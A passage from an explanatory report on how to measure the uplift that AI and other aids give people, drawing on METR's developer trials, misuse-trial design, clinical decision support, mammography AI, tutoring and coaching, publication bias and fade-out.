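METR's proposed solutions all have drawbacks. Shorter trials with higher pay could persuade more people to accept either condition. Setting the tasks centrally would stop developers from holding any back, but would make the trial less realistic. Assigning each person to use AI for everything or nothing would also lead developers to hold back fewer tasks, but it would increase refusals and require more participants.

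### Later results from METR

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. Their median estimate was that AI made them 3 times as fast, but their median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR doubts that people can answer such questions accurately, because the developers in its first trial misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that finding, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

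METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used records of 7 staff members' work with the coding agent Claude Code to estimate that AI made the assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster. The analysis treats this estimate as a soft upper bound on uplift, partly because people use AI for tasks they would not have bothered to do without it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also compared a company with its own past, using internal data, surveys and interviews. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.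 A before-and-after comparison can cover a whole company's work, which no trial has done, but it is much harder to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed.

The most promising way to handle the refusals is to give everyone AI and vary which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

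Nobody has to give up AI in a trial like this, so recruiting and keeping participants should be easier. But it measures only what the newer model adds to the older one. To estimate the total effect and track how it accumulates across models, researchers would have to link several comparisons. For example, if Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as they were without AI, multiplying by Fable 5's 1.8-fold gain over Opus 4.6 would give a total speedup of 2.7 times. This holds only if the people and tasks are similar in both comparisons, and errors build up with each link.

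Companies' staged rollouts can provide similar comparisons. An interviewee suggested to Paskov and colleagues that developers could work with academics to measure a product's effect on the people who get it first. Sudden withdrawals can also provide comparisons. An AI-generated article, Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), describes a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard on the weeks in June 2026 when a US export-control order shut off Fable 5. Most affected developers went back to Opus 4.8, and the amount of their work that projects accepted barely changed. Adopting a coding agent had made a much larger difference. The finding seems to conflict with METR's pilot, but the amount of accepted work depends on reviewers and task choice as well as coding speed.

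### Keeping the groups different

In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues conducted interviews covering 16 studies, 7 of them at least partly about misuse. Several of the problems they reported concern how well a trial can represent real misuse. Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals who may behave differently. They also have to pick one route to a harmful outcome, and finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on others. Participants know whether they have AI, so their expectations can affect how they work. Published reports often leave out basics, such as whether participants had a day or a week to work.

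Contamination occurs when people in the comparison group use the AI system anyway, which can shrink the measured difference between the groups. One interviewee expected this to be much more common than in drug trials, where the comparison group usually can't get the drug. In the example of 20% success with the internet and 24% with a model, suppose a quarter of the comparison group secretly uses the model and benefits as much as the group given it. The comparison group's success rate rises to 21%, and the measured uplift falls from 4 points to 3.

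The interviewees suggested giving participants restricted laptops, blocking AI sites on the network, and keeping the groups apart by place or schedule. Researchers can also offer an amnesty after the trial, so that people can admit to using AI without losing their pay. Kelly and colleagues also recommend keeping activity logs and screen recordings, and defining in advance what counts as following the rules. Removing the people who cheated could undo the randomization, so it is safer to keep everyone in their assigned group for the main analysis (intention-to-treat) and use the records to estimate how much the cheating diluted the effect. In the example, dividing the 3-point gap by 0.75, the difference in AI use between the groups, recovers the original 4 points.

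Participants in a misuse trial need to be motivated, as real attackers would be, but a large bonus for success also gives the comparison group a reason to cheat.

Models can also change during a trial. If an update reaches everyone in the AI group at the same time, the comparison is still fair, but the result is an average over two versions. If it reaches only some of them, or if some finish before it arrives, people in that group will have used different aids. The interviewees want providers to guarantee access to a fixed version for the length of a study. Without that, researchers can at least record which version each person used and keep the trial short. METR accepted this problem for the sake of realism in its first trial, which ran from February to June 2025 and let developers switch tools. The participant who wrote about it thought that the models available near the end needed far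 less guidance than those at the start.

Participants' skill with AI can also affect how much uplift a trial finds. An interviewee from an AI company expected someone who had never used AI to show little uplift, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. In a small trial, random assignment can easily put more of the experienced users in one group. Kelly and colleagues therefore recommend measuring skill with AI before assignment and randomizing separately among people with similar experience.

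Researchers can also train all participants first. A trial of trained people comes closer to measuring what a committed attacker could gain, while a trial of untrained people estimates what the public would gain now. Training is therefore usually more useful in studies of misuse, because attackers have good reason to practise. The developers in METR's trial had a short training session in Cursor, and those who already knew the tool were slowed about as much as the others, so inexperience with it probably does not explain the slowdown.

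Kelly and colleagues cover these points in 33 guidelines, which also ask researchers to register their plans in advance, name a single main outcome, and share data and code. Most of this is standard in medicine and clearly worth adopting. Their stricter significance threshold is more debatable. For new claims about AI's effects, they recommend p < 0.005 instead of the usual p < 0.05, where p is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the aid made no difference.

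They also suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 SD. An 80% chance of detecting an effect that size at the stricter threshold requires roughly 330 to 590 people, split equally between two groups. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110. A strict threshold reduces the risk of falsely claiming that AI helps, but it also makes a trial more likely to miss real help. Missing real help may be the worse mistake when the question is whether a model helps attackers, so a safety team should pay more attention to the top of the confidence interval than to whether the result is statistically significant.

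## Choosing an outcome: good advice, correct steps or finished work

Once two groups differ only in the aid they have, researchers must decide what to score. For an aid to produce a result, it must be able to give the right answer, and the user must ask for it well, act on it and carry out the step correctly. Any other steps in the task must succeed too. Suppose a model can answer 90% of questions, and users get 80% of those answers, follow 60% of the answers they get, and carry out 70% of those correctly. Someone who depends entirely on the model will then succeed only about 30% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7). A trial can measure performance at any of these points, and it may find a large effect at one and almost none at the next.

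### Right answers lost in conversation

In a trial by Bean and colleagues, members of the public used chatbots to assess medical scenarios, and the trial recorded enough to show roughly where right answers were lost. The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when working alone and in about 69% of their conversations with participants. Participants included one in their final answer in fewer than 34.5% of cases. So in about a quarter of all cases the model could have named a relevant condition but didn't do so in the conversation, and in at least another third the model named one but the participant didn't use it.

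Users were not responsible for all of this. Of the 16 people in the transcript sample whose first message left something out, 7 supplied more symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and a model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Part of the drop comes from how the researchers measured performance. When tested alone, the models had to list conditions, while participants could ask them whatever they liked. Participants also listed 1.33 conditions on average, compared with 2.21 suggested in the conversations, so they had fewer chances to include a relevant one.

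The result also depended on which outcome the researchers scored. People using the models were worse than the comparison group at naming conditions, but about equally good at choosing what to do. The models alone chose the right action in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%. Choosing the right action probably matters more to a patient than naming the illness, so "no detectable effect" is a fairer summary than "chatbots made people worse".

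Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases the models scored above 80% while participants' success rate was below 20%. They also replaced the participants with language models acting as patients. These simulated patients identified relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios.

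### People with AI against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured people alone, AI alone and people with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g, which corrects for small samples), but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

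One set of experiments they cite shows how both can happen. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. Using the AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but accepting its every answer would have raised it by 18. At classifying bird images, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. If people and the AI made unrelated mistakes, at least one of them would be right on about 95% of the bird images (1 − 0.19 × 0.27), so people came close to choosing correctly whenever the two disagreed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

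The same pattern held across the experiments. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 where people outperformed the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI where the AI was better. Combinations also did worse when the task was to choose between set options (−0.27) than when it was to create something (+0.19), though the +0.19 could be due to chance.

Most of that AI was not generative. The same researchers have since updated the analysis, using AI agents to search for studies, read them and extract the results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 effects from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.61), but worse than whichever was better on its own, people or AI, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52).

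The second figure is less certain than the first. Only 171 of the 1,955 effects came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and choosing the higher of two noisy averages makes the standard slightly too hard to beat. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process, although a second AI agent checked more. The update includes only peer-reviewed work, which tends to test older models.

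Uplift is measured against people working alone, and on average it was positive. The combination's shortfall against the better of people alone or the model alone gives an idea of how much more people could gain by learning when to rely on the model. This makes it worth running the model alone on the same task in an uplift study. Dividing the work may also help. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this comparison was exploratory, and the experiments also differed in other ways.

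### Whether doctors act on good advice

Clinical decision support is software that prompts doctors on screen to give recommended care, such as a vaccine, a test or a safer drug. Its advice usually comes from accepted guidelines, so trials of the software mostly test whether doctors follow good advice.

*Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) combined 122 trials with about 1.2 million patients. The software raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% interval 4.0 to 7.6). In the median comparison group, 39.4% of patients received that care. An increase of 5.8 points would bring this to about 45%, still less than half.

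The effects varied widely: a quarter of the trials found gains of 10 points or more, and one found 62. Gains were 4.8 points larger when doctors had to give a reason for ignoring the advice, and 4.4 points larger when they could carry out the recommended action within the software. But these are non-randomized comparisons between trials. Kwan and colleagues could not explain most of the variation, so the average is a poor prediction for any particular system.

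Many doctors don't use the advice. *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* (Kouri, Yamada and colleagues, 2022) estimated that they use it 34.2% of the time, with an interval from 23.2% to 47.1%, as quoted by Healthcare Economist. If that rate applied to the trials that Kwan and colleagues combined, and the software had no effect when doctors ignored it, the gain where they did use it would be about 17 points (5.8 ÷ 0.342). This is very rough, because only 12.4% of otherwise eligible studies reported use. When a trial finds no effect and doesn't report use, we can't tell whether the advice was poor or nobody read it. AI trials should record use for the same reason.

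Kwan and colleagues suggest two reasons why doctors ignore prompts. Doctors see so many that they stop paying attention, and only 19 of 129 trials mentioned this problem in their design. A prompt may also fail to address what worries the doctor. For example, a message about the approved uses of a powerful antibiotic does little for a doctor worried that a very sick patient may be about to get worse.

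### From better care to better health

Thirty of those trials also reported whether patients reached a health target, such as a healthy blood pressure, or suffered an event such as a blood clot. The median improvement was 0.3 percentage points, and the middle half of results ranged from 0.7 points worse to 1.9 points better.

A modest change in care should have only a small effect on health. Suppose 40% of patients reach a blood pressure target anyway, and recommended care raises a patient's chance by 20 percentage points. Giving that care to an additional 5.8% of patients raises the overall share by only about 1.2 points (0.058 × 20). A trial would need about 1,100 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting the change in care, and about 28,000 per group for the same chance of detecting the change in health. A trial that randomized whole clinics would need even more.

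For this reason, a count of statistically significant results can make aids look less useful for health than they are. *Computerized clinical decision support systems for chronic disease management*, a review of trials published up to January 2010, found that the systems improved care in 25 of the 48 trials that measured it, and patient outcomes in 11 of the 36 that measured those. The review counted a trial as positive only if at least half of its relevant outcomes showed a statistically significant improvement. Some of the other trials may have been too small to detect a real benefit.

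AI Consult, a generative AI tool that advises clinicians during visits at Penda Health clinics in Kenya, has produced similar results. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that clinicians with access to the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. A later randomized trial followed more than 9,600 patients at 16 clinics. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports better clinical decisions but no significant change in short-term patient outcomes. According to the medical news site ReachMD, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with AI support and 2.0% of those without it.

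The better decisions may still have helped patients. With two groups of about 4,800, the 95% interval for the difference in failure rates would run from roughly 0.4 percentage points lower to 0.8 points higher, and randomizing by clinician or clinic would widen it. A 16% cut in failures would be only 0.3 points, so the trial could have missed it. But the trial gives no evidence that patients got better sooner. In a large trial in India, a childbirth checklist also improved what staff did without reducing deaths, so researchers should not assume that better steps will lead to better health.

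Trials can judge the quality of care more reliably than by grading written notes alone, without waiting for health outcomes. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, had health workers at two Nigerian clinics write a care plan for each patient and then revise it, if they wished, after feedback from a language model. Doctors who examined and treated the same patients assessed both versions without knowing which was which. The researchers also used laboratory tests for common conditions and had academic doctors review some of the written notes. Notes alone are weaker evidence because a model can make a note more complete and persuasive even if the diagnosis is wrong. Similarly, experts who grade a written plan in a misuse trial may be grading how well the model writes.

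### What patient decision aids improve

Patient decision aids, such as leaflets or websites, explain the options for a treatment or screening test and help people work out what matters to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence.

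| Outcome | Effect of the decision aid | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 107 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 |
| Choice that matches the person's informed values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 |
| Regret about the decision | No clear difference | 22 |

Most of the evidence on decision aids concerns knowledge, which researchers can test with a short questionnaire. Evidence on whether people stick to the option they chose is inadequate. *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare* (Jordan, 2024) notes that no trial measured health outcomes linked to patients' preferences.

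Knowledge is a reasonable main outcome for these aids because they are meant to help people make an informed choice. A patient who understands the options and declines surgery has not failed. Knowledge is much less informative when the question is whether someone can complete a task. A chatbot that raises a novice's score on a biology quiz by 12 points might not help the novice grow a virus.

### Computer-aided mammography

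Researchers have tested breast-screening aids on outcomes ranging from marking a cancer on an image to preventing cancers from appearing later. The older kind, computer-aided detection, marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and a radiologist decides which need follow-up. In early laboratory studies, the software did well at marking cancers on selected images. Its use in the US grew from under 5% of screening mammograms in 2001 to 74% of those in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, by 2008.

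*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) examined 625,625 mammograms from routine US practice. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women with or without the detection software. They caught 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without it, and the rate of false alarms was almost the same. Earlier comparisons in US practice had also found no improvement.

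Lehman and colleagues explain why software that can mark cancers might not help radiologists find more of them. On the most optimistic view, the software would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women while placing 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on their images. The radiologist would have to act on the one useful mark and dismiss thousands of others. The software's ability to mark cancers was therefore the wrong outcome for predicting whether more women would have their cancers found.

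A randomized trial in England was more favourable. According to *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), one reader with the software found 198 of 227 cancers and two readers without it found 199. Recalls for further tests were slightly more common with the software (3.9% compared with 3.4%). Two readers usually find more cancers than one, so the software seems to have helped about as much as a second reader. The English trial is better evidence of what such software can do, because the US study was observational and clinics that used the software may have differed from those that did not. The US figures may still be a better guide to everyday use, where nobody was studying the readers.

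Newer AI has done better. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of a Swedish trial that randomized 105,934 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other, AI assigned each mammogram to one radiologist or two and marked suspicious areas. The AI therefore did part of the work as well as giving advice.

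| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers appearing between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The detection rates come from the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

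Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, were the main outcome because screening either missed them or they grew quickly afterwards. They were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% interval runs from 35% less common to 18% more common. Gommers and colleagues had planned to treat AI as no worse than standard reading if they could rule out a 20% increase, and the result met that test. This is strong evidence that screening can use less of radiologists' time without much harm, but not that AI prevents interval cancers.

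Sensitivity can improve even if interval cancers don't fall, because it is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI it was 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, it would still have risen to about 78% because screening found more cancers. Finding those extra cancers is a benefit if treating them early helps, and most were small and invasive, which is encouraging. But some might have been found in time at the next screening, or never have caused harm. Comparing deaths from breast cancer would show whether finding them early helped, but measuring a difference would take many more years and probably many more women.

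### When a task has several steps

Many tasks, including most routes to serious harm, require a series of steps to succeed. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is the product of the chances at each step:

P(task) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

If a task requires four independent steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing the task is about 6%. If an aid raises each step's chance to 60%, the chance of completing the task rises to about 13%. The effect of the same 10-point gain at each step depends heavily on the starting point.

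| Success at each of four steps | Success at the whole task | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 30% | 0.2% to 0.8% | 0.7 points | 5.1 |
| 50% to 60% | 6% to 13% | 7 points | 2.1 |
| 80% to 90% | 41% to 66% | 25 points | 1.6 |

The risk ratio for the whole task is the product of the ratios for the steps, so four ratios of 1.2 give about 2.1. An aid therefore does most for the final result when it greatly improves the odds at a step people rarely complete. If one step stays at 5%, total success cannot exceed 5%, even if the aid makes every other step certain. If the other three steps are at 50%, the total is 0.6%. Raising all three to 60% takes the total to 1.1%, while raising the hard step from 5% to 10% takes it to 1.25%. Averaging success rates across the steps would make the first improvement look much larger, at 7.5 percentage points against 1.25.

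The steps in a real task are rarely independent. Suppose half of people pass each step 90% of the time and the other half 10%. The average pass rate at every step is still 50%, but because the same people keep succeeding, 33% finish all four steps, compared with the 6% predicted by multiplying the averages.

People can also retry a failed step. If someone has three independent attempts at each 50% step, the chance of passing a step rises to 87.5%, and the chance of finishing all four rises to 59%. Twenty attempts give a 64% chance of passing even a 5% step. Retrying helps only if the person can tell that an attempt has failed and has the time and materials to repeat it. A single-attempt trial could therefore understate the value of a model that helps people recognise failures.

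Scoring steps as well as the finished task makes a trial more sensitive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 13% in completed tasks, researchers need about 300 people per group. If the task has four steps and everyone attempts all of them, researchers need only about 100 per group to compare the average number of steps completed. The reduction is smaller if the same people tend to pass every step. The finished task should still be the main outcome when a decision depends on it, because people may complete more steps without finishing more tasks.

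Biology trials that score each step of laboratory work can mislead if they compare only the people who reached a later step, because AI can change who gets that far. Suppose that, of 100 people without AI, the 20 most able reach the third step and 12 of them pass it. Of 100 people with AI, 40 reach it and 20 pass. AI would seem to do harm if researchers compared only those who reached the step, since 50% passed with AI and 60% without, yet it raised the number who passed from 12 to 20. Counting everyone who started avoids this mistake. Researchers can test the third step separately by giving every participant a correct result from the second, but they will then not see how earlier errors affect later work.

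## Predicting how an effect changes with time and scale

A trial measures an effect on particular people over a particular period. People who act on the result usually want to know how large the effect will be a year later, or among thousands of people instead of a hundred. These are separate predictions, because an effect can fade over time without shrinking when a programme expands, and vice versa.

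### Smaller effects in larger programmes

In teacher coaching, a coach watches a teacher's lessons and gives feedback over several months. *The Effect of Teacher Coaching on Instruction and Achievement* (Kraft, Blazar and Hogan, 2018) combined 60 studies, 56 of them randomized. Coaching improved teaching by 0.49 SD, as rated by observers who did not know which teachers had a coach, and raised pupils' test scores by 0.18 SD. Both effects were much smaller in studies with 100 or more teachers.

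Tutoring programmes also tend to have smaller effects at larger scale. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) combined 265 randomized trials and found an average gain of 0.42 SD. The gain was 0.55 SD in programmes for fewer than 100 pupils and 0.14 SD in those for 1,000 or more. The second figure is imprecise because only nine studies were that large, but non-randomized evaluations of even bigger programmes suggest similar or smaller effects. Nashville's schools tutored more than 4,000 pupils, which raised reading scores by 0.09 SD but did not raise mathematics scores. The UK's national programme raised primary pupils' scores by 0.06 SD at most.

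Nudges are small changes in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a reminder or a simpler letter. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with trials run by two US government teams. The trials measured take-up, such as the share of people getting a vaccine. Nudges in the journal trials raised it by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 in the government trials.

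| Aid and outcome | Smaller or published trials | Larger or government trials | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher coaching, quality of teaching | 0.63 SD | 0.34 SD | 54% |
| Teacher coaching, pupils' scores | 0.28 SD | 0.10 SD | 35% |
| Tutoring, pupils' scores | 0.55 SD | 0.14 SD | 25% |
| Nudges, take-up | 8.7 points | 1.4 points | 16% |

These comparisons are between different programmes rather than stages of one programme as it grew, so the last column reflects both losses from expansion and other differences between the studies.

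### How much of the gap is publication bias

Publication bias occurs when researchers write up, or journals accept, mainly the trials that found an effect. It makes effects look larger than they were, especially in small trials. In a 2020 working paper, DellaVigna and Linos report that the median nudge in the journals had 484 people in its group and could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 percentage points or more. The median government nudge had about 10,000 people and could reliably detect effects as small as 0.8 points.

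Suppose every nudge truly adds 2 points and journals publish only statistically significant gains. About 14% of trials of the smaller size would find a significant gain, and those trials would report an average gain of about 5.6 points, because a trial that small can reach significance only if it overestimates the effect by chance. Nearly all trials of the larger size would find a significant gain, and their average would be close to 2 points.

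The government teams kept records of every trial, whatever the result, so publication bias could not affect their average. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that trials without a significant result were only about a tenth as likely to appear in journals as trials with one. Correcting for this reduced the published average to 3.2 points, but that figure is very uncertain, with a standard error of 1.9. In the working paper, they concluded that publication bias could explain the whole gap between the two averages. In the 2022 version, they put the share at about 70%, which would leave roughly 2 of the 7.3 points for other causes.

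The kind of nudge probably explains much of the rest, since academics used more face-to-face contact and the government teams relied on letters and emails. The two explanations overlap because face-to-face trials also tend to be small, so their shares of the gap cannot be added together. In the working paper, differences between the nudges and trials could account for two thirds of the gap when the researchers ignored sample size.

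Publication bias seems to matter less in the education studies. For teacher coaching, Kraft and colleagues estimated how many unfavourable results were missing and filled them in, which reduced the effect on teaching from 0.49 to 0.34 SD and the effect on pupils from 0.18 to 0.14 SD. The evidence on tutoring is mixed. Results did not cluster suspiciously just past the significance threshold, but effects averaged 0.45 SD in peer-reviewed studies and 0.22 SD in other reports. The other reports were also more recent, and effects are generally smaller in recent tutoring trials.

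### Delivery, participants and the comparison group

Programmes often deliver less to each person as they expand. According to Education Week (2025), research favours tutoring at least three times a week, for about 50 hours over a semester, but schools struggle to provide that much. The Hechinger Report describes a 2023–24 trial that randomly assigned 9,000 US students to tutoring and 11,000 to a comparison group. Tutored students gained only one or two months of extra learning. Each minute of tutoring seemed to help as much as in earlier research, but students got too few minutes.

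In the coaching studies, programmes with more hours of coaching did not have larger effects. The skill of the coaches may matter more. An earlier experiment found that some coaches improved teaching much more than others, and a large programme has to recruit and train many coaches. To expand, one literacy programme coached teachers less often, used research assistants as coaches and replaced conversations with written feedback, and the programme had no effect.

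Larger programmes also reach different people. Small coaching studies often worked with volunteers, whereas large ones included teachers with little interest in being coached. Kraft, Schueler and Falken suspect that tutoring programmes similarly reach pupils who benefit less as the programmes expand, but could not test this directly. Part of the apparent decline may also come from measuring effects in SDs, if small programmes select pupils with more similar scores.

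An effect can also shrink because the comparison group starts getting more help. Before the pandemic, comparison students often got no extra help. In the 2023–24 trial, more than three quarters of all students had computer-assisted lessons in reading or mathematics, and many had extra practice periods. Tutoring could therefore have taught students as much as before while adding less to what they would have learned without it.

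These causes call for different corrections. Publication bias means the first estimate was too high. Giving people the full programme can fix weaker delivery, but it will not restore the old difference if the comparison group has caught up.

### What remains after the help ends

A trial of coaching for college students shows why it matters how researchers measure fade-out. Bettinger and Baker (2013), in *The Effects of Student Coaching*, studied 13,555 students, most older than typical undergraduates. Coaches from the company InsideTrack contacted students over about two semesters to help them plan their time and deal with problems outside class. InsideTrack divided each list of students into two similar groups and coached one, chosen by coin flip.

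| Months after the start | Still enrolled without coaching | Gain from coaching | Gain relative to the uncoached group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 58.0% | 5.2 points | 9% |
| 12 | 43.5% | 5.3 points | 12% |
| 18 | 28.6% | 4.3 points | 15% |
| 24 | 24.2% | 3.4 points | 14% |

In the year after coaching ended, the gain in retention fell by about a third, from 5.3 to 3.4 percentage points, though it did not fall in relative terms. Students in both groups kept leaving during that year. If the extra students whom coaching had retained had left at the same rate as everyone else, the gain would have shrunk to about 2.9 points, so there is no sign that the benefit wore off once the calls stopped.

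Several cohorts had no results at 24 months, but this does not explain the drop in points, because the 12-month gain was also about 5 points in the cohorts that had them. InsideTrack supplied the data and had a commercial interest in the result, which weakens the evidence. What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service that reviews education research, considered only the cohorts with well-executed lotteries and reports that 66% of coached students were enrolled at 12 months, compared with 61% of the others. Bettinger and Baker had graduation data for only three cohorts. Coaching added 4 points to a graduation rate of 31% in those cohorts, but chance could fairly easily produce a difference of that size.

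In the BetterBirth trial, birth attendants' practice slipped back after coaching ended (Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues, 2017, *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India*). The trial covered 60 pairs of health facilities in Uttar Pradesh. For eight months, coaches visited one randomly chosen facility in each pair and encouraged attendants to use a checklist of essential practices, such as washing hands and taking the mother's blood pressure. After two months of coaching, attendants at coached facilities carried out 73% of the practices that observers measured, compared with 42% at the other facilities. Four months after coaching ended, the figures were 62% and 44%, so the gain had fallen from 31 percentage points to 18.

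Poor delivery of the programme does not explain the decline, since facilities received an average of 42 of the 43 planned visits. Staff used the checklist less, at 57% of admissions early in the programme and 17% after coaching ended. They may have forgotten it, run out of copies or decided that they already knew it. The habit was also weak during coaching. *Improving Adherence to Essential Birth Practices Using the WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist* reports that after two months, adherence to a subset of practices was 24 points lower when no coach was present.

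The checklist did not measurably improve health. Among more than 157,000 births, 15.1% at coached facilities and 15.3% at the others ended in a death, or in a serious complication for the mother, within seven days. The 95% interval runs from 17% fewer to 18% more, so it just includes the 15% reduction the researchers had hoped for. Fade-out cannot be the main reason for this result, because outcomes were no better during the months of intensive coaching. Barnhart, Spiegelman and colleagues (2020), in *Coaching Intensity, Adherence to Essential Birth Practices, and Health Outcomes*, found that more frequent coaching was associated with better practice but not with better health. Some important practices remained rare, and the programme did not provide medicines or clinical training.

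The longest follow-up comes from a trial of management advice at 17 textile firms near Mumbai. Consultants spent a month at every plant, treatment and comparison alike, diagnosing problems and recommending 38 standard practices, such as recording defects and maintaining looms before they broke. They then spent four more months helping the treatment plants adopt them. At first, treatment plants raised the share of practices they used by 38 percentage points and comparison plants by 12. Output rose by 9% relative to the comparison firms, and the researchers estimated that annual profit rose by about $325,000 per plant.

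Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the plants in 2017 and reported the results in *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2018). Treatment plants had used 25% of the practices before the trial and 60% in 2011. By 2017 they were down to 46%, having lost 40% of that gain, but the comparison plants had slipped too, from 40% to 32%. After adjusting for where the plants started, the gap between the groups was 21 points in 2011 and 20 points in 2017.

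More than half of the practices that treatment plants dropped were dropped when a new plant manager arrived, so organisations can lose what they have learned through turnover even if no individual forgets anything. Plants were also likely to drop written displays and some tasks that needed a manager's attention every day, but none that had adopted preventive maintenance gave it up. This may partly explain why the factories kept more of their gain than the birth attendants did, since a maintenance schedule can become routine, whereas someone has to pick up a checklist at every birth. All of these estimates are rough because they come from only 17 firms.

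### Whether AI uplift will shrink or grow

AI trials are small enough for publication bias to be a serious problem. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants, which is enough to detect an effect of about 0.53 SD if researchers split them into two equal groups. If the true effect were 0.2 SD and researchers published only significant gains, the average published effect would be about 0.48 SD, more than twice the true effect.

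For misuse, however, published estimates could instead be too low. A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to publicise trials that found little uplift and say less about the others. Halving every published estimate would then make the error worse. The best solution is for developers to register all their trials and report every result, as the government nudge teams did in their internal records.

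Weaker delivery is less of a concern for AI than for coaching. A programme that grows from five coaches to 500 has to hire people who may be less skilled, but a model can give its millionth user the same quality of help as its first. The support around the model may not expand so easily. Trial participants often have training, protected time and payment for finishing the task. Employees who get the same model with none of these may hardly use it, much as staff in India stopped using the checklist. People determined to cause harm are less likely to lose interest in this way.

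As AI spreads, the comparison group will catch up, so an employer should expect a smaller advantage over competitors. The total risk from AI will be no smaller. Forgetting matters mainly if people lose access to AI.

Two other changes increase uplift, and neither had a close equivalent in the older trials. Models improve, so the aid people have next year will probably be better than the one in the trial. METR's two developer trials suggest that AI has already become more useful to experienced programmers, and newer models also give better laboratory advice. Users improve too, as they learn what to ask and share methods that work. People can also build better software around a model even if its weights never change.

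Coaching and tutoring can improve too, but usually only through deliberate work. *Cheaper (and More Effective) by the Dozen* (2025) describes 12 rapid randomized experiments that researchers used to refine a tutoring programme. An AI company, by contrast, can update a model for all its users in a day.

Whether to expect an effect to grow or shrink therefore depends on the claim. If a firm wants to know how much one fixed model will help all its staff, the older evidence is a good reason to expect a smaller effect than in a pilot with enthusiastic volunteers. If a regulator wants to know how much AI in general will help people next year, compared with the tools available at a fixed earlier date, improvements in models will probably outweigh the factors that shrink the effect. A safety team should be especially reluctant to lower an estimate to account for weak delivery or fading interest,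 since neither is likely to limit the most committed attackers.

### Setting an expiry date and a range

An uplift result should come with a date after which nobody relies on it without new evidence, and a range for the effect until then. A confidence interval alone is too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty from testing a limited number of people under the trial's conditions. In the tutoring analysis, Kraft and colleagues found an average effect of 0.42 SD, but the prediction interval, which estimates where the effect of one new programme is likely to fall, ran from −0.31 to 1.16.

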